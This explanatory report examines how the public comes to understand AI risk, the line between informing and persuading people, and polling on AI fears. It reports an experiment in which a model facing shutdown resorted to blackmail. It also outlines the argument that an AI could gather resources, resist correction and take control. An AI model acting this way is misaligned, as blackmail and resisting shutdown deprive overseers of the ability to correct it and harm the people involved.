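# How the public comes to understand AI risk, and how informing people differs from persuading them

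## What is AI risk, and who has tried to explain it to the public?

AI risk means the possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI), from present ones such as fraud and job loss to the loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. Few people can check the technical claims themselves, so most form their views from news, from their own use of chatbots, and from experts, companies, political parties and campaign groups, some of which now pay to reach them. These communicators have different aims, and a single video can both inform and persuade. Informing people means helping them understand the issue well enough to choose by their own values. Persuading them means trying to move them towards a belief or action that the communicator has chosen.

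### The kinds of AI risk

Misuse is harm that people do using AI. For example, a man might use an image generator to turn photographs of an acquaintance into pornography, then post the result. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, counts the women in such deepfakes among the people AI already hurts.

AI can cause social and economic harm even when no one acts maliciously. An insurer that automates its claims desk can put its clerks out of work without breaking any law. Such losses can fall unevenly. The same article cites a UN report which found that occupations dominated by women are almost twice as likely to have high automation potential as those dominated by men.

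Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developers and users do not want, and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. One widely retold example is an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, in which a model facing shutdown resorted to blackmail. The widely repeated figure was a blackmail rate of 96%. The Chinese article *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", Huxiu, 2026) points out that the researchers had deliberately removed every acceptable alternative. Under normal conditions the rate was zero, and nobody had seen the behaviour in real use.

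An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The argument that AI poses one is mostly about losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its aims line by line, and they can check its behaviour only in situations they think to test, so its aims may differ from the ones they intended. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more money, computers and influence, and harder to reach after a shutdown, which gives the system a reason to gather resources and resist correction. If it could out-plan everyone, it might gain what Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence*, an online reference page, calls a "decisive strategic advantage", and people would have no way to regain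 control. Even without consciousness or ill will, the system could cause people to die because it had another use for the things that keep them alive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, concludes that humanity is nowhere near ready for superintelligence and so should not build it.

Many specialists reject at least the claim that the danger is urgent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from spring 2026, reported that most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. These experts think the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. The article gives no survey figure to support "most".

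### A decade of talking to insiders

People who worried that AI could cause extinction had been organising for years before many of them addressed the public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade on nonprofits and grants meant to convince elite institutions that the danger was serious. The money also paid for training people who went on to jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. One of the largest funders was the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its 2016 explanation of its interest in the problem, the foundation judged how neglected the problem was by mapping the researchers, funders and "key institutions" whose work was relevant to it.

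Part of the reasoning was that only a small number of people built the systems or drafted the policies, so an hour with one of them seemed worth more than an hour with anybody else. There was also a fear that if the public and politicians heard that superintelligence was possible and enormously powerful, some of them might want it first, which would start a race. Transformer considers that fear justified in hindsight, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* spread the warning widely but also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT.

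The third reason was distortion. Open Philanthropy complained in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support*, a note on one of its grants, that media discussion of AI risk was "often unclear and poorly informed". The general case came from Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, an essay for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible by quantitative reasoning, and it supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety, the field that works on preventing AI catastrophes. Vaughan compared the spread of ideas to the children's game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes a little with every player. Channels differ in how much of the original survives, and he proposed judging them on four points:

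- breadth, or how many ideas the channel has room for;
- depth, or how much nuance each idea can keep;
- environment, or whether the audience is in a setting where people revise their opinions;
- feedback, or whether the speaker can see misunderstandings and adjust.

A long private conversation does well on all four, while a political quarrel on Twitter fails them all. Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people do most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. A fifteen-page philosophy paper had set out the qualifications, but the press reduced the idea to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." He feared that such publicity makes more people aware of an idea but puts off some who would have liked the full version. The Centre therefore moved away from mass media and towards books, podcasts and meetings in person.

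The essay was about effective altruism in general, and its evidence was a handful of headlines. Vaughan did not measure what readers of those headlines came to believe. A later reply, *Why we’re getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, accepted the model but disputed the conclusion about social media. It argued that staying silent on social media does not keep an idea intact, because other people describe it anyway, so readers encounter an "almost you" pieced together from second-hand accounts.

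Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credits the insider strategy with transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. But such gains depended on who held office. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU began to delay and weaken its law. The strategy also looked odd from outside. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, remarked that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong.

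The Existential Risk Observatory has tried to inform the public since 2021. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy*, its founder counts four pieces in TIME and about 35 others in six countries.

### The turn to the public

This changed in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) dates the institute's own outreach to an article its senior researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in TIME early that year. He wrote that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. Yudkowsky then gave a TED talk.

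On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It was newsworthy because of who signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology also signed, but no leader of Meta did. The release also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI a threat to humanity's future.

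The organisers kept the text short on purpose. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the sentence was meant to make it common knowledge that prominent experts shared the concern. The organisers said in the accompanying announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to bring extinction further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming like cranks. Readers learn who is worried and how worried they are, but the sentence gives no argument for the concern. In that respect it took the insider strategy to a mass audience and relied on the authority of experts.

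In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its main audience was policymakers, but the general public also mattered because elected politicians want to please voters. Advisers had told MIRI to be more diplomatic. It declined, arguing that many insiders agreed with it in private but gave a watered-down version in public, and that audiences know when someone is manipulating them. MIRI was trying to persuade people by saying outright what it believed.

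The strategy also proposed a short book for general readers, with an online reference for the nuance the book would have to leave out. This pairing is one practical answer to Vaughan's worry. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, appeared in 2025. Soares toured with it, and in early 2026 he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

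### Paying for an audience

By 2026 several organisations had concluded that the quickest way to reach a large audience was to pay people who already had one. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that also briefs legislators, sponsored established YouTube channels, including the science programme SciShow. The careers charity 80,000 Hours made its own films, and *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) describes their results. The Frame Fellowship brought 11 creators to San Francisco for eight weeks. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, it found further funding or contracts for 60% of them, from ControlAI and others.

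| What | Who made or paid for it | Views | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and 2026 | ControlAI | just over 8,000 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| One paid YouTube collaboration, 2025 | ControlAI | 1.6 million | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| One sponsored SciShow episode | ControlAI | 1.8 million | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| More than 260 pieces by Frame fellows, early 2026 | Frame Fellowship | over 7 million (estimate) | *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* |
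| "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", 2025 | 80,000 Hours | 8.9 million | Messinger |
| "If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one", 2025 | 80,000 Hours | 2.7 million | Messinger |

The first 80,000 Hours film drew 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time. That averages about nine minutes per view, which is long enough to follow an argument, but nobody can tell from these figures whether viewers did.

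The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence, is a major funder of creators' work on AI risk. It had backed 30 creator projects by spring 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. On its application page, *Digital Media Accelerator*, FLI asks for work that raises "awareness and understanding" and requires creators to disclose its support. It also describes AI companies there as racing recklessly, so the program promotes a particular view as well as understanding. According to Huxiu, a separate FLI advertising campaign cost $8 million. In one of the advertisements, a mother talks about her child's suicide.

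*How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* proposes a way for funders to measure success. The method multiplies the minutes people spend watching by three scores, for the importance of the audience, how well the message gets across, and how closely it matches the funder's own values, then divides by cost. The values score runs from 1, for the message the funder most wants to send, to −1, for its exact opposite. A film that presented both sides fairly could score near zero on that scale however much its viewers learned. One creator disputed the inputs, and his corrections raised his own result from 18 to 389 adjusted minutes per dollar.

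The old worry about distortion returned with the new channels. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI dangers, told an audience of creators about a video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment that had flopped. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

Opponents of regulation also pay creators. Huxiu reports that Build American AI pays them $5,000 for an optimistic post. The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that a lobbying group had offered her money to warn that AI would destroy humanity. She said the group would not name its funder and had already settled the script, the citations and even the look of fear. She refused the offer, and said that most such deals are not disclosed.

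One of the most viewed warnings of 2026 came on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 24.1 million views within about two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Leading AI scientists backed the warning, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, but a month later Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's power. Both can be true, since a sincere warning may still help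 sell the product.

People in AI safety still disagree about the turn to a popular movement. The writer Anton Leicht told Transformer that such a movement could squander the field's best assets, which are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He also said that extinction might drop off the agenda as people with other grievances joined. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will legislate anyway, and that organised constituencies will shape the result. They disagree about what works politically, which is a separate question from whether the public ends up understanding the issue.

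### Four ways of communicating AI risk

Research on risk communication distinguishes purposes that campaigners tend to treat as one. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* lists four: fostering understanding, changing behaviour, building trust in the institutions that handle a risk, and giving people procedures for dialogue and democratic planning. But the guide calls "inform people about AI risk" too vague a goal and suggests informing them so that they choose careers in reducing it, which is persuasion by the definitions used here.

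The approaches compared below tend to serve different purposes on that list. Persuasive campaigns, such as MIRI's book and many of the sponsored videos, try to get people to accept a conclusion or support a demand that the campaigners have chosen. In messages led by experts and other elites, typified by the CAIS statement, well-known people publicly endorse a claim so that others will take it seriously on their word. Civic education prepares people to take part in public decisions about AI without telling them what to decide. In citizen deliberation, a group drawn by lot from the population hears evidence, questions experts and reaches its own judgement through debate.

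## How does informing people differ from persuading them?

In the 1970s, companies promoting nuclear power and genetic engineering asked a group of psychologists to help them get across how large the benefits were and how small the risks. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists, recalled the request in Fleck's interview *Baruch Fischhoff* (2020). The companies believed that people resisted their technologies because they did not understand them, but they had already decided what anyone who understood would conclude. By that standard, a person who studied reactors for a year and still opposed them had failed to understand. Advocates on any side of the AI debate can make the same mistake, including those who believe that lawmakers need information rather than persuasion.

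### Informing and influencing

A standard account of the difference comes from *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), in which an expert committee of the US National Research Council advised government and large companies on how to talk to the public about hazards. It describes two purposes, informing and influencing (its word for persuading), which often coexist in one message. For example, the document accompanying a regulator's new rule usually summarises the evidence and also defends the decision. People can be informed without knowing everything the experts know, and more precision is useful only if it would help them decide.

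The Council arranges the techniques of risk communication along a range from pure information to deception. In roughly its order, with examples from AI, they are:

| Technique | What the communicator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | Chooses which facts to include and stress | A leaflet prints job losses in bold and puts extinction in a footnote |
| Framing | Picks one of several ways to present the same facts | "A 5% chance of catastrophe" instead of "a 95% chance of avoiding it" |
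| Risk comparison | Sets an unfamiliar risk beside a familiar one | "Would you board a plane with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing?" |
| Persuasive use of facts | Selects and orders evidence to make a case | A video lists six safety tests that AI models failed and none that they passed |
| Appeal to authority | Reports who holds a position | The signatures under the CAIS statement |
| Appeal to emotion | Uses fear, guilt or parental concern | The Future of Life Institute's advertisement with a bereaved mother |
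| Deception | Lies, exaggerates or omits a vital qualification | Someone quotes the 96% blackmail rate, knowing that the researchers had removed the model's acceptable alternatives, and leaves that out |

How far a technique departs from pure information depends on how it is used. A list of signatories helps a reader who cannot judge the technical arguments and wants to know who is worried, but it misleads if it leaves the reader thinking that nearly all experts agree. Because many of these techniques can serve either purpose, audiences often cannot tell whether they are being informed or persuaded, and some communicators exploit this by presenting persuasion as information. The National Research Council warns that this tactic works best when nobody notices it, and that exposure can ruin the source's credibility.

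It also separates a successful message from a successful process of communication. A message succeeds for its sponsor if it has the effect the sponsor wanted. An anti-drug campaign in which famous athletes plead with teenagers is a success if it keeps some of them from addiction, even if they learn nothing new about heroin. The process succeeds if the people affected by an issue understand it better and are satisfied that they know enough, within the limits of available knowledge. The committee added the condition about satisfaction because people reject accurate information from a source they distrust, and so learn nothing from it. Neither condition depends on what people then decide, since someone can know all the risks of smoking or skydiving and still choose to do it.

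On this view, an openly one-sided message can still contribute to an informed debate. Judges and elected officials often learn about a controversy by comparing the arguments of parties they know are trying to persuade them.

The Council's model case is the siting of a hazardous waste plant in Greensboro, North Carolina. The manager of the company, ECOFLO, gave residents detailed answers, showed them around and changed the plans after talking to the fire department and a citizens' task force. The final hearing took 15 minutes and the plant went ahead. Another company had failed there shortly before, when residents could get no information from it. The case supports openness, but it ends with the sponsor getting its plant. A well-informed refusal would have met the Council's standard equally well and illustrated it better.

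The standard is easy to lose sight of. The chapter on goals in *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), a US Food and Drug Administration guide written by its advisers, cites the Council for the view that risk communication succeeds when it "contributes to the outcomes its sponsor desires". In its chapter on purposes, the Council uses that phrase to describe how advocates judge their own messages, then explains why an informed debate needs something else. The guide does quote the Council's other standard, about adequately informing the decision maker, a few pages later.

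### Communication that leaves the choice open

In a different chapter of the FDA guide, Fischhoff distinguishes persuasive from non-persuasive communication. Persuasive communication encourages behaviour the communicator considers desirable, such as leaving a dangerous place. Non-persuasive communication helps people make independent choices where they could legitimately differ, such as whether to have an operation that has both risks and benefits. *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, 2017) draws a similar line for floods. A mandatory evacuation applies to everyone in the flood zone, so officials may be justified in pushing people to leave. Whether to buy flood insurance depends on a household's preferences, so people need information and should decide for themselves.

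Most questions about AI policy are more like the insurance example than the evacuation example. Technical expertise alone does not settle whether to slow AI development, because the answer also depends on how someone weighs a chance of catastrophe against delays in cures or income, and on whom they trust to enforce a slowdown.

Fischhoff's three tests of adequacy apply to both kinds of communication. A communication must contain the facts that might change a significant fraction of people's choices, people must be able to find those facts, and they must understand them well enough to choose soundly. The first test, materiality, helps a communicator decide what to leave out. One analysis examined a common operation on the carotid artery, which lowers the risk of stroke but carries risks of its own. It estimated that learning about the risk of death should lead 15% of patients to decline the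 operation, compared with 5% for stroke, 3% for facial paralysis and 0.01% for broken teeth. A leaflet covering the first three risks would serve most patients, though Fischhoff adds that it is important not to hide the others.

Communicators often guess wrong about what matters to their audience. In a study Fischhoff describes, Downs and colleagues interviewed first-time mothers about vaccination and compared their concerns with the messages in circulation. Vaccine sceptics addressed those concerns better than public health officials did, because the officials did not explain their own view of vaccine safety in their messages. An AI safety group could fail in the same way if it explains superintelligence at length to people who want to know whether a slowdown would work and what they would have to give up for it.

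Brown (2024), in *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, distinguishes informing from persuading by why the communicator selects some facts over others. Someone who informs selects what the recipient would think relevant, given the recipient's values, while a persuader selects what will produce a particular belief or action. Omission alone does not make a message persuasive, because all short messages leave things out. Brown is most critical of "sneaky" persuasion, which looks like neutral information. For example, a message might report a drug's benefit as a relative risk and its harm as an absolute one, such as a 25% lower risk of heart attack and a 0.1% risk of liver injury. For a patient whose risk of heart attack was 2%, that 25% is a fall of half a percentage point. A lurid poster against drink-driving is more open, because people can see that it is meant to persuade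 them.

In 2020 Blastland and colleagues condensed this approach into five rules for evidence communication, published as a commentary in Nature. As Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, summarise them, communicators should:

- inform people's choices and not push them towards one option;
- offer balance but not false balance, which means giving both benefits and costs while acknowledging where the weight of evidence lies;
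- disclose uncertainties;
- state how good the evidence is;
- identify misinformation in circulation and answer it in advance.

Many officials fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them the audience's trust. Kerr and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In April 2021 they gave unvaccinated British adults one of several texts about COVID-19 vaccines. One was persuasive, based on the National Health Service's website, and simply called the vaccines safe and effective. Another followed the five rules and included trial results, the frequency of side effects and what scientists did not yet know. The two groups who read these texts, 1,959 people in all, trusted them about equally (5.28 and 5.39 on a seven-point scale) and were equally willing to get vaccinated.

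The second experiment had 1,034 participants and was about building a nuclear power station. Readers trusted the balanced text slightly more than one based on government policy documents (4.92 against 4.70), but those who read the government-based text supported the power station more. In both experiments, the balanced text's advantage in trust over the persuasive one was largest among people who had been sceptical beforehand.

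Following the rules therefore did not reduce trust, but it may have led to less support. Nobody had asked the participants about the planned station before they read the texts, so the persuasive text may have raised support, the balanced one may have lowered it, or both. Both persuasive texts argued for a technology. Most campaigns about AI risk argue against one, and the experiments did not test that.

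Policy is also harder to summarise than medicine. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, the Cambridge group behind the five rules, points out in *Communicating the potential outcomes of policies* that a policy has winners and losers, that its effects on money, health and the environment come in different units, and that these effects may take much longer to appear and be much less certain. These difficulties would all apply to a balanced page on whether to pause AI development.

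### How to tell whether a message has worked

Researchers measure persuasion by how much further an audience moves towards the source's view than a control group of similar people who did not get the message. They need the control group because opinions also drift with the news, and some people change their answer just from being asked twice. Assigning people to the groups at random makes it likely that any clear difference afterwards comes from the message.

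In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a March 2026 Harvard talk about Soares's book to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and people who have just heard a warning may feel some pressure to sound more worried. Even with a control group, the study would have measured only how much the talk changed people's estimates, not how much they learned from it.

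To find out whether people are better informed, researchers have to measure other things:

- *Knowledge.* They can ask factual questions that bear on the choice, including some whose answers are awkward for the communicator.
- *Grasp of opposing arguments.* They can ask people to state the best case against their own position, then let those who hold the opposing view judge whether the summary is fair.
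- *Fit between position and values.* They can ask what people care about, and check whether the policy they favour would serve it, given the facts.

Fit is the hardest of these to measure. Fischhoff's comprehension test compares the decisions of people who received a communication with those that fully informed people would make. The National Research Council uses a similar criterion for officials: they know enough when the remaining information would give them no reason to choose differently. A researcher could approximate both tests by giving a random part of the audience a much longer briefing. If these people reach different positions from people with similar values who saw only the short message, the short message left out something that mattered.

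Measures of persuasion and measures of information can give opposite results. Suppose that 20 out of 100 readers of an article begin to support strict AI rules and another 20 stop supporting them, because each now sees more clearly which policy suits their values. Average support is unchanged, so the article has had no net persuasive effect, even though it helped 40 people find a position that suits them better. A frightening advertisement might change average support by shifting 20 people in the same direction without teaching them anything.

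### One survey, five messages

A communicator can often choose between accurate figures that give different impressions. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using several versions of a question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to Kestin and Soares, the 1,321 answers to it had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked by size. The mean is higher because some researchers gave much larger numbers, which raise the average but not the median.

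A full message based on these figures might read:

In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. At least half said 5% or less, but the average was 16% because some gave much higher estimates. The question set no deadline. These are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases. The researchers who answered may not be typical, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

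A communicator with a side to take could write something shorter.

| | Written to alarm | Written to reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | "In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment at 16% on average." | "In a 2023 survey, at least half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment at 5% or less." |
| Misleading | "Scientists have found a one-in-six chance that AI will kill everyone." | "AI researchers agree that AI is no threat to humanity's survival." |

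Both selective messages would pass a fact-check, but one gives readers a figure three times as high as the other does. The misleading messages also distort the evidence. The alarming one presents guesses as a finding and disempowerment as death, and it omits that at least half the researchers gave less than a third of the figure it quotes. The reassuring one treats a one-in-twenty chance as zero and claims an agreement among researchers that the gap between the median and the mean rules out.

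### How true statements can mislead

Selecting evidence can mislead people even if every piece is sound. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI. She then learns of an experimental result that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, she should multiply her odds by three. Her odds were 1 to 9, so they become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 3 in 12, or 25%.

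Now suppose there is a second, independent result that is three times as likely if the danger is *not* real. It divides Ana's odds by three, returning them to 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Someone who tells her only about the first result says nothing false, but leaves her at 25% when the evidence as a whole supports 10%.

The gap widens with each omission. Three such results on each side would cancel out. A campaign that reported only the three alarming ones would raise Ana's estimate from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%, while one that reported only the three reassuring ones would lower it to below 0.5%.

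Ana can correct for selected evidence if she knows that the source is selecting it. A campaigner who looks for alarming results will probably find one whether or not the danger is real, so a result the campaigner shows her is weaker evidence than one she comes across by chance, and it should change her view less. When the persuasion is disguised, she takes the selected evidence for a fair sample and doesn't make this correction. This is a practical reason to agree with Brown that disguised persuasion is worse than open advocacy.

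### Objections to the distinction

Some scholars doubt that anyone can inform without persuading. A text published by The Communication Initiative cites Salmon, who argued in 1989 that even a purely factual health campaign persuades, because it has to frame its subject somehow. The full message about the survey could be accused of this, since it gives the 5% before the 16% and mentions the chance of disaster without the chance of avoiding it. Such choices can affect people's judgments. In one experiment that the National Research Council describes, a vaccine cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it less attractive when it was described as working in half of cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common strains.

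The Council accepts that probably no message can reach non-experts without some highlighting or framing, but argues that communicators can limit these techniques by following guidelines for content and having critics with different views review the message. The review is needed because nobody has a complete list of the ways wording can bias people. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin consider it ethically imperative to consult experts on opposing sides when a topic is contested. Communicators can also give a figure both ways, as a 5% chance of disaster and a 95% chance of avoiding it, so that readers notice if their reaction depends on the wording. These steps don't make a message perfectly neutral, but they can produce one that people on both sides accept as fair, as they would not accept the 16% figure on its own.

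True information also changes minds, and often should. If the first result were the only evidence, Ana should move to 25%, and whoever told her about it would have informed her. So a change of opinion does not distinguish persuading from informing. A better test is whether the communicator would have passed on an equally relevant fact that moved people the other way. The companies that approached Fischhoff wanted the public to hear about large benefits and small risks, and they would probably have been less keen to publicise the reverse.

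An informative message can also include advice. Brown allows it to make a recommendation, since many people want to know what professionals would do, and Kerr and colleagues note that a message could follow all five rules and still end by openly recommending one option. A campaign film could inform its viewers if it presented the best evidence against its own conclusion and explained why that evidence didn't convince its makers. Viewers can check whether the film includes any such evidence even though they cannot see its makers' intentions.

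Neutrality can mislead when the evidence is lopsided. Suppose that the reassuring result Ana hears about is weaker than the alarming one, and only twice as likely if the danger is not real as if it is. Together the two results should leave her at odds of 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. A presenter who treats them as equally strong, for the sake of fairness, leaves her at 10%. The second of the five rules excludes this false balance. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin report that scientists are increasingly certain that climate change is real and largely human-made, but less certain about when and where the most severe floods and heat waves will come. An honest account is therefore firm on the first point and tentative on the second. An account of AI risk can likewise be firm that people already use AI to make fake pornography of women they know, and tentative about the probability of extinction. But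 someone has to judge how lopsided the evidence is, and committed campaigners are badly placed to do so alone.

The argument that urgency justifies persuasion is harder to answer. If a catastrophe may be close, patient explanation could be too slow, and the nuclear experiment suggests that it could also win less support. Officials sometimes have good reason to persuade. The FDA guide describes a recall of contaminated eggs in which the agency had no interest in helping people weigh the pros and cons of eating them. When evidence emerged that certain chemicals endangered the ozone layer, some US officials pressed the highest levels of government to support a treaty limiting production of the chemicals, and the National Research Council declined to say that such advocacy is always wrong. Brown leaves room for an exception in emergencies, most plausibly where third parties stand to suffer large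 harms, and human extinction would be the extreme case.

The FDA guide says communicators should try to change behaviour only if they know the best course of action. They knew it in the egg recall, but AI specialists disagree about the size of the danger, and those who think it grave disagree about the remedy. The National Research Council adds that before a public body tries to persuade people, a legitimate public process must have decided that persuasion serves an important purpose, as when Congress wrote the warnings on cigarette packets. It contrasts this with a federal energy office that distributed 78,000 pamphlets defending nuclear power during a Californian referendum campaign in 1976. The pamphlets drew a critical official report and outrage in Congress. People commonly hold private campaigners to a looser standard, which leaves them free to argue openly for a conclusion, but the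 Council's committee ruled out deception altogether.

An urgent warning does not need exaggeration. In October 2005, researchers asked public health experts how likely it was that bird flu would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. Most said around 10%. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that this was ample reason for concern because the experts expected the disease to kill 15% of those who caught it. The press coverage never gave the probability. When no pandemic followed, anyone who had taken officials to mean a 70% chance had reason to think them alarmist.

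Urgency also makes errors more harmful. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons programmes, wanting a document it could use to argue for its policy. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) recounts that an official review later found no deliberate distortion, but did find that the dossier had dropped or blurred the secret assessments' warnings about the limits of the intelligence. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons of mass destruction. The people who removed those warnings may well have believed that the threat was real and pressing, but the public needed the warnings to judge whether it was.

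## What do people say about AI risk, and how settled are their views?

By autumn 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and nearly three-quarters said they were concerned it could threaten human survival. How much these figures mean depends on exactly what the pollster asked, who answered, and whether respondents already had a view.

### Where Americans stood in autumn 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys for the website Our World in Data. In all five, the pollsters picked people at random instead of taking volunteers. The questions differed, but negative answers about AI outnumbered positive ones in every survey. For example, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% said they were more concerned than excited, while 9% were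 more excited than concerned. In an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

That autumn, pollsters also asked about particular dangers and policies. The table gives results from two polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was released on September 30. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and a Chicago research institute, ran on September 24–28. The first question in the table is quoted and the others are paraphrased.

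| Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Which concerns you more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it? | 52% humans, 33% AI agents, 12% no opinion | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |
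| Which of four options for the pace of AI development is closest to your view? | 47% slow down, 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, a quarter about right | Labow |
| How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | about 80% extremely or very important | Labow |

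The second question made respondents choose between two fears, even if they were terrified of both, so the 33% is not the share who worry about AI acting by itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. It also found that they wanted to slow development rather than stop it, which fits Quinnipiac's result.

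Quinnipiac's survival figure may partly reflect the run of warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded the poll. But general opinion of AI had hardly changed. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March.

### What "concerned" means

Roser concludes from Quinnipiac's 73% that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if "a risk" means any chance, but Quinnipiac did not ask how big the chance was. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) raised this problem about a similar YouGov question. Respondents might have been reporting how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mixture.

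Figures are lower when polls ask about likelihood. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between May 29 and June 3 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Figures are lower still when the question sets a deadline. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated from a survey of 2,444 adults that 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, but only 9% thought so for the next ten. In the same survey, 72% said that in daily life they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all.

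An answer of "likely" can mean little when a pollster asks about a list of disasters. In 2023 YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In the same survey, 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans really expected an alien invasion. Some respondents apparently call almost any listed catastrophe "somewhat likely", and the 44% must include some of them.

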